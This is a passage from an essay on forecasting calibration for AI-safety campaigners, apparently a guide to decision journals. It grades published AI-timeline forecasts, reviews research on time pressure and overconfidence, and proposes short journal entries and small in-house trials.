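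The director's most important forecasts concern her own campaign or the long-term future of her field of expertise, the categories with the worst records. She shouldn't expect an hour of training to help with these as much as it helped volunteers forecasting foreign elections. For her own projects, she would do better to stay close to the base rate.

### What a trial of decision journals would need

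None of these studies randomly assigned people to keep a decision journal. Both trained and untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project wrote explanations of their forecasts, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether writing helped. The closest evidence is the experiment by Walters and Fernbach, in which investors who looked up their past returns became less optimistic in the same sitting. The claim that journals reduce overconfidence is therefore inferred from research on the separate practices that journals combine.

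A proper trial would be large. Suppose a journal reduced overconfidence by as much as training did for people working alone, which was 2.3 points. Individual forecasters in the project differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9.5² / 2.3² ≈ 270

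people in each group, and each would have to answer about as many questions as the volunteers did. An effect twice as large would need only about 70 in each group. No single AI safety organisation could run such a trial, but a funder might be able to run one across its grantees.

The control group is also hard to design, because researchers can't measure overconfidence without asking people for forecasts, and writing forecasts is half of what a journal involves. They could leave the control group alone for a year and then give everyone the same questions. A third group could record forecasts without reviewing them, which would show whether the benefit comes from writing the entry or from going back to it. Ideally, outsiders would also judge each group's decisions, since people could become better calibrated and still choose the same plans.

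## What graded forecasts about AI show

The director's plan depends on her forecast that AI will do most AI research within two years. She has no obvious base rate for this, so the closest evidence is the record of other people who have forecast AI progress. Many of them share her belief that little time is left. If they habitually expect AI to progress faster than it does, she should move her dates later.

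### How the authors of AI 2027 graded their scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, with dates and figures that people could check later. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading American company around the start of 2027. By the end of that year, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

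*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, gave the measurable predictions a multiplier for the pace of progress. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion by June, after two or three months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at a little under half the predicted pace.

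Overall, the group found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The group also judged that most of its unmeasured predictions were on pace, though it admitted that some had been easy. For example, it had predicted that AI companies would have a written document describing how their models should behave, which was already true in April 2025. It had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at zero to two months. A reader asked how the group could grade that prediction without naming the leading company.

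A pace can be turned into a date. If the scenario starts at 2025.25 and automates coding at 2027.0, then at a pace of *m*

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/*m*.

At 65%, AI takes over coding in December 2027.

### Why the pace changes with the method

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group thought computing power was a weaker measure of progress than what AI could do, so it averaged within each category before averaging across categories. This seems reasonable, and it made the scenario look worse than a plain average would have. A group that wants to avoid suspicion should still choose its averaging method when it writes the forecasts.

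| Grading | Method | Pace | Date for automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Categories weighted equally | 58–66% | November 2027 to April 2028 |
| February 2026 | Mean of single predictions | 75% | End of July 2027 |
| February 2026 | Median of single predictions | 84% | End of April 2027 |
| August 2026 | Several methods and sets of measures | 70–90% | March to September 2027 |

The dates in the table assume a constant pace. In February the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved its date from late 2027 to mid-2028. That adjustment moves the date about as much as the choice of average does.

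Revised baselines can matter even more. The lowest grade was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. It had moved at 17% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point. After the scenario came out, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had published a randomised trial in which software developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them.

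As an invented example, suppose the authors thought AI was speeding up research by 20% in April 2025 and would speed it up by 40% at the end of the year. If the true figures were 5% and 22%, the speedup grew by 17 percentage points instead of 20, or 85% of the predicted growth. But it ended only 2 points above the authors' starting estimate, so a grader using that estimate as the baseline would put the pace at 10% of what was predicted. The 85% figure is the better guide to how fast AI is improving, while the 10% figure is the better guide to how far it is behind the scenario.

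A mistake in a graph had a similar effect. METR estimates AI's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a path from the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained the mistake.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and left out a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. Some of the rise was probably real. Lifland commented at Second Thoughts that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend within a few months, and that revenue was further ahead than before. But Lifland and his co-authors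 didn't say how much of the rise came from changing the list of predictions. Old predictions should stay on the list, as void ones should, because removing a bad result improves the average whatever the reason.

### The scenario was faster than its authors expected

A grade for the scenario only partly reflects its authors' accuracy, because some of their own forecasts were later than its timeline by the time it was published. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the scenario's rapid takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than people was 2030. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, not the year by which they thought the chance reached 50%.

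By the same rough arithmetic, automating coding in mid-2030, Lifland's median, requires a third of the scenario's pace. So a pace of 65% was too slow for the scenario but about twice as fast as his median implied. For Kokotajlo, a takeoff beginning in mid-2028 would imply a pace of about 54%.

A scenario can easily run faster than its authors' overall forecasts if they choose the most likely next event at each stage. Suppose a plan has ten consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. A planner who picks the most likely time for each step will write a ten-month plan, but the most likely total is eighteen months, and the chance of finishing in ten is 0.6%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, but they also compared it with trends and revised it, so this effect may explain only part of the difference.

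Newspapers also confused the two kinds of forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and others had compared its old most likely year with its new median. This comparison exaggerated the change in its forecasts, which was still considerable.

### Longer timelines in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures come from subtracting the 1.5 years reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

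| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his median to a later date, partly because he corrected errors in the forecasting model and partly because of METR's trial. In early 2026 he and Kokotajlo both shortened their timelines after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need a time horizon of three years to automate coding, but he lowered that to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

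In August they were slightly more confident because three methods of forecasting when coding would be automated gave similar dates. Kokotajlo thought the results were independent. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that the effect would be that large by November.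 They now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, AI will be good enough that a company would prefer it to all its human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

If METR is right, the August model was too confident that progress would be slow. Lifland wrote in August that he was glad the median forecast he made in 2025 for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028. By November he expected AI to pass a more advanced milestone in 2027. By that forecast, the model's date was too late, and his adjustment had made the error worse.

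However, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are overreacting. He thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, and that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match experts in fields where data are harder to collect.

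The evidence changed over those two years, so changing a forecast twice isn't a fault in itself. But the forecasts in the table are also hard to grade because their meaning changed. In August the group decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some forecasters hadn't allowed for them. If governments now slow AI development, the newer forecasts will be void because their assumption failed, and graders could disagree about how to score the older ones.

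### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest's survey from the start of 2025 is easier to grade because everyone answered the same questions and many gave ranges. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

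The last column gives the share of people's 80% ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
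| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters surveyed were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, some forecasters seem to have ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

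The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A fourth question was void because OpenAI removed the category.

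The ranges are more encouraging. Of the 906 usable ones, 77.5% contained the result, close to the intended 80% and far above the finance chiefs' 31.5%. But only about a third of respondents gave ranges, perhaps the more careful third, and there were only seven results. The share of ranges containing the result was 81% for the five technical questions and 65% for revenue and public concern.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.39). People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. So neither a director with short timelines nor her critics can settle their dispute by pointing to her record of forecasting benchmarks.

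The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on when people answered the survey. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the announcement seems to have made people overshoot slightly.

### Predicting the technology and predicting the response

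A plan like the director's depends on what AI can do and on how officials, voters and companies respond. Forecasters seem to have had more trouble predicting the response. In their August grading, Lifland and colleagues called public attention to AI their "biggest predictive error". The survey question they used is a narrow proxy for attention, and they think AI has become much more prominent even though the answers haven't changed. But the 421 forecasters also expected more public concern than a similar question found.

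The section of AI 2027 about China in mid-2026 shows the same divide. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one measure gives a gap of seven months. It put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 12%, which still seems reasonable to the authors. It also described the Chinese Communist Party merging the country's AI projects, but the authors saw no sign of that. Kokotajlo made a related mistake in a 2021 scenario, and has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

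Customers, however, responded faster than expected, so the lesson about slow reactions doesn't apply to all of society. Companies can buy a useful product within weeks, but a government has to agree on a policy, and voters who worry about AI may worry more about prices. A campaign for a law depends on voters and officials, so rapid AI progress is weak evidence that the campaign will succeed quickly.

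The annual State of AI Report (2026) appears to support this distinction. It says its predictions are better for the technology and its builders than for dealmakers and governments. Counting partial successes as half, its 2018–2024 forecasts scored 75% on the AI industry and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment, which had just four forecasts apiece. The gap nearly disappears when the topics are grouped differently, with research and hardware together scoring 56% and policy and geopolitics together scoring 55%.

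### Grades without probabilities

By 2026 the State of AI Report had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The report leaves the original wording unchanged and publishes a reason for every verdict, which is better practice than most forecasters follow. The forecasters grade their own predictions, though, and their success rate rises from 48% to 57% if partial successes get half credit.

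Neither figure shows whether they were overconfident. If they had given each forecast a 50% chance, they would have expected 34 or 35 hits, and 33 would be excellent calibration. If they had given each one 80%, they would have expected 55, and their Brier score would be a poor 0.35. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because many of their forecasts concerned unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing. They may be right, but nobody can measure their skill without probabilities or someone else's forecasts on the same questions.

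They say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but it took until about 2022. A director who knew that chips would matter but expected it three years too early might have spent her whole budget before anyone would listen.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", is even harder to grade. In mid-2026 an outsider rated three of its eight main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong claim was that openly available models would fade. The best of them were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary models, though some people objected to the rating because the very best models were still proprietary. "On track" describes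 a trend before its deadline, so it doesn't grade a claim as true or false. And "strikingly plausible" could mean 20% or 70%, so Aschenbrenner could claim some credit whether or not AGI arrives by 2027.

### Forecasters who were too slow

People who expected slow progress have made some of the largest errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and AI experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

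Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they don't seem to expect slow change in every field. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

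Neither superforecasters nor experts are reliably better at forecasting AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest for 2023 in which forecasters underestimated AI progress and experts underestimated it even more. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

The pattern has continued in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. More than four-fifths of the increase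 the experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

Specialists who follow AI closely can also underestimate its progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author says he underestimated how much better AI does on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected its time horizon on them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times.

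### Which way the errors point

The larger technical errors in these records since 2021 came from expecting progress to be too slow, so the records don't show a general bias towards expecting AI too soon. AI 2027 did predict faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and most forecasters made the same mistake on SWE-bench. There is better evidence that forecasters expect public concern and government action too soon, but it comes from a few questions and two overlapping groups of forecasters.

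Graded forecasts about AI show some evidence of overconfidence. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI results that soon arrived, and the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that METR's estimate implies had happened by November. Both put too much probability on slower progress. The 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey are the best direct test of calibration here. They were about right for technical questions and too narrow for the other two.

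All these forecasts concern one technology over about five years, so they share causes, just as the director's ten do. Forecasters who underestimated progress from 2021 to 2026 did so during one long run of rapid advances, and a few years of stagnation could make the optimists look worst. The director therefore has reason to widen her range for when AI will do most AI research, without moving the middle of it. For her forecasts of what the government will do, however, she has some reason to expect things to take longer than she thinks.

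## Keeping a journal when time is short

The director was tired, anxious and rushed when she wrote her entry, and her three forecasts that depended on fast AI progress all failed. The rush may be to blame, but hurrying is different from believing that time is short, and only hurrying has had much laboratory study.

### Whether time pressure makes people overconfident

Time pressure made people less confident in some experiments. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* compared people who had 10 minutes, 20 minutes or unlimited time to solve Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles. Compared with those who had unlimited time, the 10-minute group was 0.59 standard deviations less accurate and 0.69 less confident. They seem to have noticed that they were doing worse. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answering clinical questions were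 46% more confident in their answers under low time pressure than under high time pressure.

Other experiments found hardly any change. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, asked 97 nurses and nursing students to judge whether simulated patients were at risk of a crisis such as cardiac arrest. They had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 patients and no limit for the other 13. Neither accuracy nor average confidence differed significantly between the two sets. Participants tended to be too cautious about easy cases and too confident about hard ones. With the time limit, they were more confident about easy cases and less confident about hard ones, which if anything helped. The timed cases always came first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

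People who get worse at a task without noticing become overconfident even if their confidence stays the same. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* (Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman, 2026) found a hint of this among 209 people solving Sudoku puzzles online. Those asked to finish the study in 20 minutes solved 67.9% of the puzzles, against 73.8% for those given 30 minutes, but their confidence was not significantly different (*p* = 0.056). However, the time limit did not significantly predict overconfidence, and the researchers ran the two conditions one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

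Time pressure may affect how much people rely on advice more than how confident they feel. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made pathology estimates with advice from an AI system. Their average confidence was 3.63 out of 5 under time pressure and 3.65 without it. But they followed the AI's advice more closely under pressure, scoring 0.55 rather than 0.49 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. A director who asks an AI model to check a rushed plan should therefore write down her own probabilities first.

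Stress might also make it harder for people to tell their good judgements from their bad ones. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, researchers gave 46 men a stress hormone or a placebo. The hormone made the men worse at monitoring their own performance, but it didn't affect the performance itself or make them feel stressed. A journal's field for mental state might therefore not capture such an effect. *Hot metacognition* found no average change in a memory task after a stressful experience, only a decline among the people who reacted most strongly.

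Uncertain times may be a bigger problem than deadlines. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that finance chiefs gave overly narrow ranges for stock market returns, and that these ranges missed most often when the market was most uncertain. Their 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time overall and 59% of the time in the calmest quarters. In uncertain periods they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough. These executives were not necessarily in a hurry, so the result doesn't show how urgency affects predictions, but it suggests that a leader's usual ranges will be least reliable when conditions are changing fast.

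None of these experiments resembles the director's situation. The longest time limit was 30 minutes, while she has believed for months that AI will transform the world within a few years. Such a belief could plausibly cause overconfidence by making people consider fewer alternatives. In *The Need for Closure*, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that can make people closed-minded. *What makes you so sure?* (1987) found that people thought of fewer alternative hypotheses when their need for structure was high. If urgency has this effect, a journal might show people considering fewer options before it shows their scores getting worse.

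### A correct belief and the bias it may bring

A person can have good reason to hurry without being overconfident. A 10% chance of disaster within two years may justify dropping other work, even though it probably won't happen. *What you can do about AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project in 2025, gave this advice under the heading "Act with urgency but not certainty". The team's median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032, and it told readers who couldn't help immediately to consider preparing for AGI after 2027.

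Urgency becomes a bias when it changes people's judgement of things it has no bearing on. Short timelines are a reason to expect rapid gains on AI tests, but not to think that a committee will invite the group to speak or that the group's plan is right.

The director can check her own record for this bias. Three of her forecasts depended on short timelines. She gave the other seven an average probability of 69%, so she expected 4.8 of them to come true, and five did. Seven forecasts are too few to prove much, but there is no sign in them that urgency made her overconfident about everything. The problem seems to be her forecast of AI progress and her reasoning about the deadline.

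AI safety writers disagree about how much urgency distorts judgement. Elias Schmied argues in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) that people in the field can't be sure whether their work helps or harms, since a badly designed law, for example, could make things worse. They therefore need to judge their plans carefully, but in Schmied's view trying very hard "deeply distorts our epistemics", our ability to form accurate beliefs. It encourages people to bend the evidence to fit their goal and leaves them less room to question that goal. Schmied cites no experiment, saying only in a footnote that the effect is well known in psychology.

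A commenter replied that individual bias might not matter if the group as a whole is rational, just as a court can reach a fair verdict after hearing two one-sided lawyers. Schmied answered that the comparison with a market or court of ideas is too hopeful, because nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. A journal can at least provide some feedback about the next few months.

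Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, worries more about delay. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that a new AI model has opened a brief window of political attention. If the chance of an AI takeover is about even, he thinks, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of locking in a bad policy. He applied the same reasoning to the article, writing that he "preferred to ship quickly rather than not ship at all". Despite the hurry, he warned readers that he had a conflict of interest and expected some of his claims not to survive further thought.

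Anna Salamon takes a position between them in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). She thinks how far people should depart from normal life depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep may help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year. She believes people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, and so should build general abilities, including calibration.

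A reader who reviewed her essay admitted to being "drawn to scenarios where all the moves are forced moves". In a fire, nobody has to take responsibility for weighing awkward trade-offs, because there are none. The danger is that a strategist who finds forced moves comforting may come to believe that a choice is forced when it isn't.

### From the entry to a changed decision

A journal can improve decisions only if people write the entry, some forecasts come due while the group can still act, people believe the grades, and the grades then change what they do. Urgency can prevent any of these steps. If each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, there is only a 24% chance that all four happen.

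Writing the entry is the easiest step to skip. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that national security officials often make important choices under stress and with too little time for formal analysis. In a small group, the person who should write the entry is usually the one with the most urgent work. A director can protect this step by refusing to announce or spend money on a large decision until its entry exists. She can check whether the rule is being followed by counting how many large decisions have an entry dated before the announcement.

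The forecasts also have to come due early enough. Only one of the ten in the director's entry had a deadline within 90 days. It concerned answering the consultation, which was mostly under her control, so for the first three months she could not have learned from the record that outside events were not going as she expected.

Forecasts can also come due without anyone reviewing them. AI Futures Project intends to update its AI timelines regularly, but its update for the second quarter of 2026 didn't appear until August. The group blamed this partly on the rush to publish AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which was released on 9 July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It also needed time to publish a post on regulation and improve its forecasting model. The group did complete the review, including new grades for AI 2027, and there is no sign that the delay did any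 harm. But if people whose main work is forecasting can fall behind, a campaign group probably will too.

Then people have to believe the grades. Someone who feels that disaster is near can easily read a failed forecast as "early" instead of false, especially if the next piece of AI news is dramatic. It helps to agree on the grading rule in advance and to ask the author to write down, before seeing the grade, what a failure would mean. Finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges only slightly after the stock market's return fell outside them, even though they could hardly dispute the return.

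The last step is the hardest, because a group in a hurry may have started two more projects by the time it reviews the first. The six campaigners will have made promises to officials, and sending them back to research will look like giving up. Reversing the decision is easier if the group agreed in advance on a condition for doing so, because nobody has to win the argument again. The group can also read out the grades from its last two decisions before it votes on the next one. If the grades haven't changed any plans after several reviews, either the plans were good or the group is only going through the motions.

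### A ten-minute entry

When there isn't time for the full template, five fields are enough. This is how the director might have filled them in on 30 November 2026:

| Field | Minutes | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | On 4 January, six of our twelve staff leave research to campaign for a year for compulsory outside testing. |
| Strongest reason against | 2 | The head of research gives AI only a 20% chance of doing most AI research by November 2028. If she is right, we are giving up research that we had time to finish. |
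| Three forecasts due within 90 days | 5 | (1) Our main funder tells us in writing by 31 January that it supports the campaign: 85%. (2) The best AI agent's score on a named test of month-long research projects rises by at least ten points by 28 February: 70%. (3) An official working on the AI bill meets us to discuss compulsory testing by 28 February: 60%. |
| Condition for reversing | 1 | If forecast 1 fails, four people return to research. |
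| Review date | 1 | 1 March 2027, for 30 minutes. A board member grades the forecasts beforehand. |

The three forecasts test different assumptions, and only the second is directly about AI progress. Writing the first would have prompted the director to ask her funder about the campaign at the start. The funder might have said yes in January and still refused the grant in September, but a refusal in January would have saved the group eight months of planning around money it wouldn't get.

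Forecasts that come due this soon are fairly easy to find, because urgent arguments often contain a trend. Segerie counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control of AI, and estimates that the number doubles every five and a half months. If that rate holds, the count should reach about 58 three months later. Anyone whose plan relies on that trend can record this forecast in a minute.

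The short entry leaves out the rejected options, the range of outcomes and everyone else's probabilities, which the writer can add over the following days in a separate, dated note. Leaving questions open can be sensible. In *Useful vices for wicked problems*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, recalls asking whether his colleagues would rather spend another 100 hours on a difficult question or write a few sentences giving their best guess and move on. They recorded many such questions at the end of their reports, and he believes they eventually returned to nearly all of them.

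Keeping the journal takes little time compared with the work a large decision commits. Six people working for a year is roughly 10,500 hours. If all twelve staff spend ten minutes on private forecasts, the board member spends half an hour grading, and everyone attends a 30-minute review, the total is about nine hours, or less than 0.1% of that. Suppose the review could bring four people back to research nine months early, redirecting about 5,300 hours. If those hours would otherwise have been wasted, a 0.2% chance of prompting this change is enough to justify the time spent on the journal. A review can also prompt a group to abandon a good plan, so the chance of a correct reversal has to exceed the chance of a mistaken one by about 0.2 percentage points. For a decision that commits one person for a week, nine hours would be too many, and the writer would do better to make only the ten-minute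 forecast or skip the entry.

### Objections from people in a hurry

Lack of time is a real objection even though an entry takes only ten minutes, because a director's attention is scarce and an entry can start an argument that lasts all afternoon. Political opportunities can also pass quickly. If a minister's office wants an answer within the hour, the director should give it and write the entry the next morning, labelled as late. But few decisions that commit people for a year have to be made within the hour. By Salamon's reasoning, a group can set aside its normal habits for a few hours, but not for every decision over several years.

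A more serious objection is that a small group will never have enough outcomes to measure its accuracy. The director can't avoid this problem, but she can often act on less evidence than a researcher would want. Suppose she thinks her 90% forecasts are equally likely to come true 90% of the time or only 60% of the time. One failure would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 80%, since failures are four times as common at that rate. This isn't proof, and it depends on her starting guess, but it is a good reason to get a second opinion before the next large commitment. A single outcome can also be enough to meet a condition for reversing a decision, even if no one knows whether she is calibrated.

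She can also get a first measure of her staff's overconfidence without waiting for outcomes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed officials and found similar biases in their answers about current facts and future events. Her staff could take a quiz in under an hour, assigning probabilities to 30 or 40 factual statements about AI policy. The quiz would measure quick intuitions rather than considered plans, so it can supplement the journal but not replace it.

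If the director is right about AI, she will be able to score many of her predictions only after she has made her most important choices. If she is wrong, she will have plenty of time to learn from her record. The journal is therefore most useful in the future she thinks less likely, but she gave that future a 35% chance, and it is the one in which moving half her staff was most likely a mistake. Even if she is right, she can hold eight 90-day reviews in two years, and the first few could still change a good deal. If the campaign is meant to prevent a disaster, though, she cannot learn in time whether it succeeded, and that is the outcome she cares about most.

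The last objection is that doubt weakens commitment. The philosopher William James imagined a climber who can escape from a bad position only by leaping across a gap, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can. Staff may likewise work harder for a director who is sure the bill will pass than for one who gives it a 30% chance, and donors may also prefer the more confident director. But the director had several options, unlike the climber, and confidence that helps someone carry out a plan can mislead them when they are choosing it. She can decide using honest probabilities and then commit fully until the review date. A 30% chance can be well worth a year's work if success matters enough. Some people will still lose heart when they see the number, which is a real drawback of sharing it. The alternative is to recruit them by pretending to be confident, which they may discover anyway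 if the bill fails.

### A test an organisation could run

A twelve-person group could test whether the short entry reduces its own overconfidence. Before each large decision, someone not involved in the plan writes three forecasts due within 90 days, each worded so that "true" is the result the plan needs. That person then picks six of the twelve at random. Before giving their probabilities, these six write down the strongest reason against the plan and a condition for reversing it, and look at the group's past grades. The other six give only their probabilities. Picking again for each decision prevents a few unusually confident people from always being in the same half.

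Each half's overconfidence about the plan is its average stated probability minus the share of forecasts that come true. Both halves forecast the same events, so that share is the same for both, and luck with the outcomes can't favour either half. The difference in overconfidence is therefore just the difference between their average probabilities, which the group knows on the day, without waiting for grades.

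This makes the test much smaller than one that compares different people answering different questions. Suppose the entry lowers the average probability by 7.5 points, and individuals' averages for the same decision have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The group would then need about 15 decisions, or 45 forecasts, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Lower probabilities are an improvement only if the original ones were too high, so the group also needs to check the outcomes. If events that the staff call 85% likely without the entry happen 70% of the time, detecting the difference takes about 42 independent forecasts. With three forecasts per decision and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number rises to about 67, or 23 decisions. At two decisions a month, the group would have its answer in about 15 months. It would probably have to include some smaller decisions to reach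 that rate. Many of the forecasts should not depend on AI progress, because otherwise one surprising year could decide the result.

People who use the form one month may still remember to look for objections the next month, when they are in the half that doesn't use it. This would make the entry seem less useful than it is. The test also can't separate the effect of writing down an objection from the effect of seeing old grades, unless the group tests them one at a time.

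The same design could test urgency more directly than the laboratory experiments did. Half the staff would give their probabilities before leaving a tense meeting, and the other half the next morning, before hearing any more news. If the first half's forecasts are consistently higher and turn out to be too high, the group has good evidence that it should wait until the next morning to make decisions. If there is no difference, it can stop worrying about the meetings and examine its beliefs about AI.

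Testing whether reviews change decisions requires several teams, because people in the same team will hear about each other's reviews. A funder could ask its grantees to write ten-minute entries, then randomly choose half the grantees to get a call on each review date. It would count how often teams reversed a decision when their own condition for doing so was met. If 30% did so without a call and 80% with one, about 15 decisions that met their condition in each half would be enough to detect the difference. If a third of decisions met their condition, that would take around 90 decisions, and more if decisions by the same team tend to go the same way. An outsider who doesn't know which teams got calls should also judge whether each reversal was sensible, since a team can follow its own rule and still abandon a good plan.
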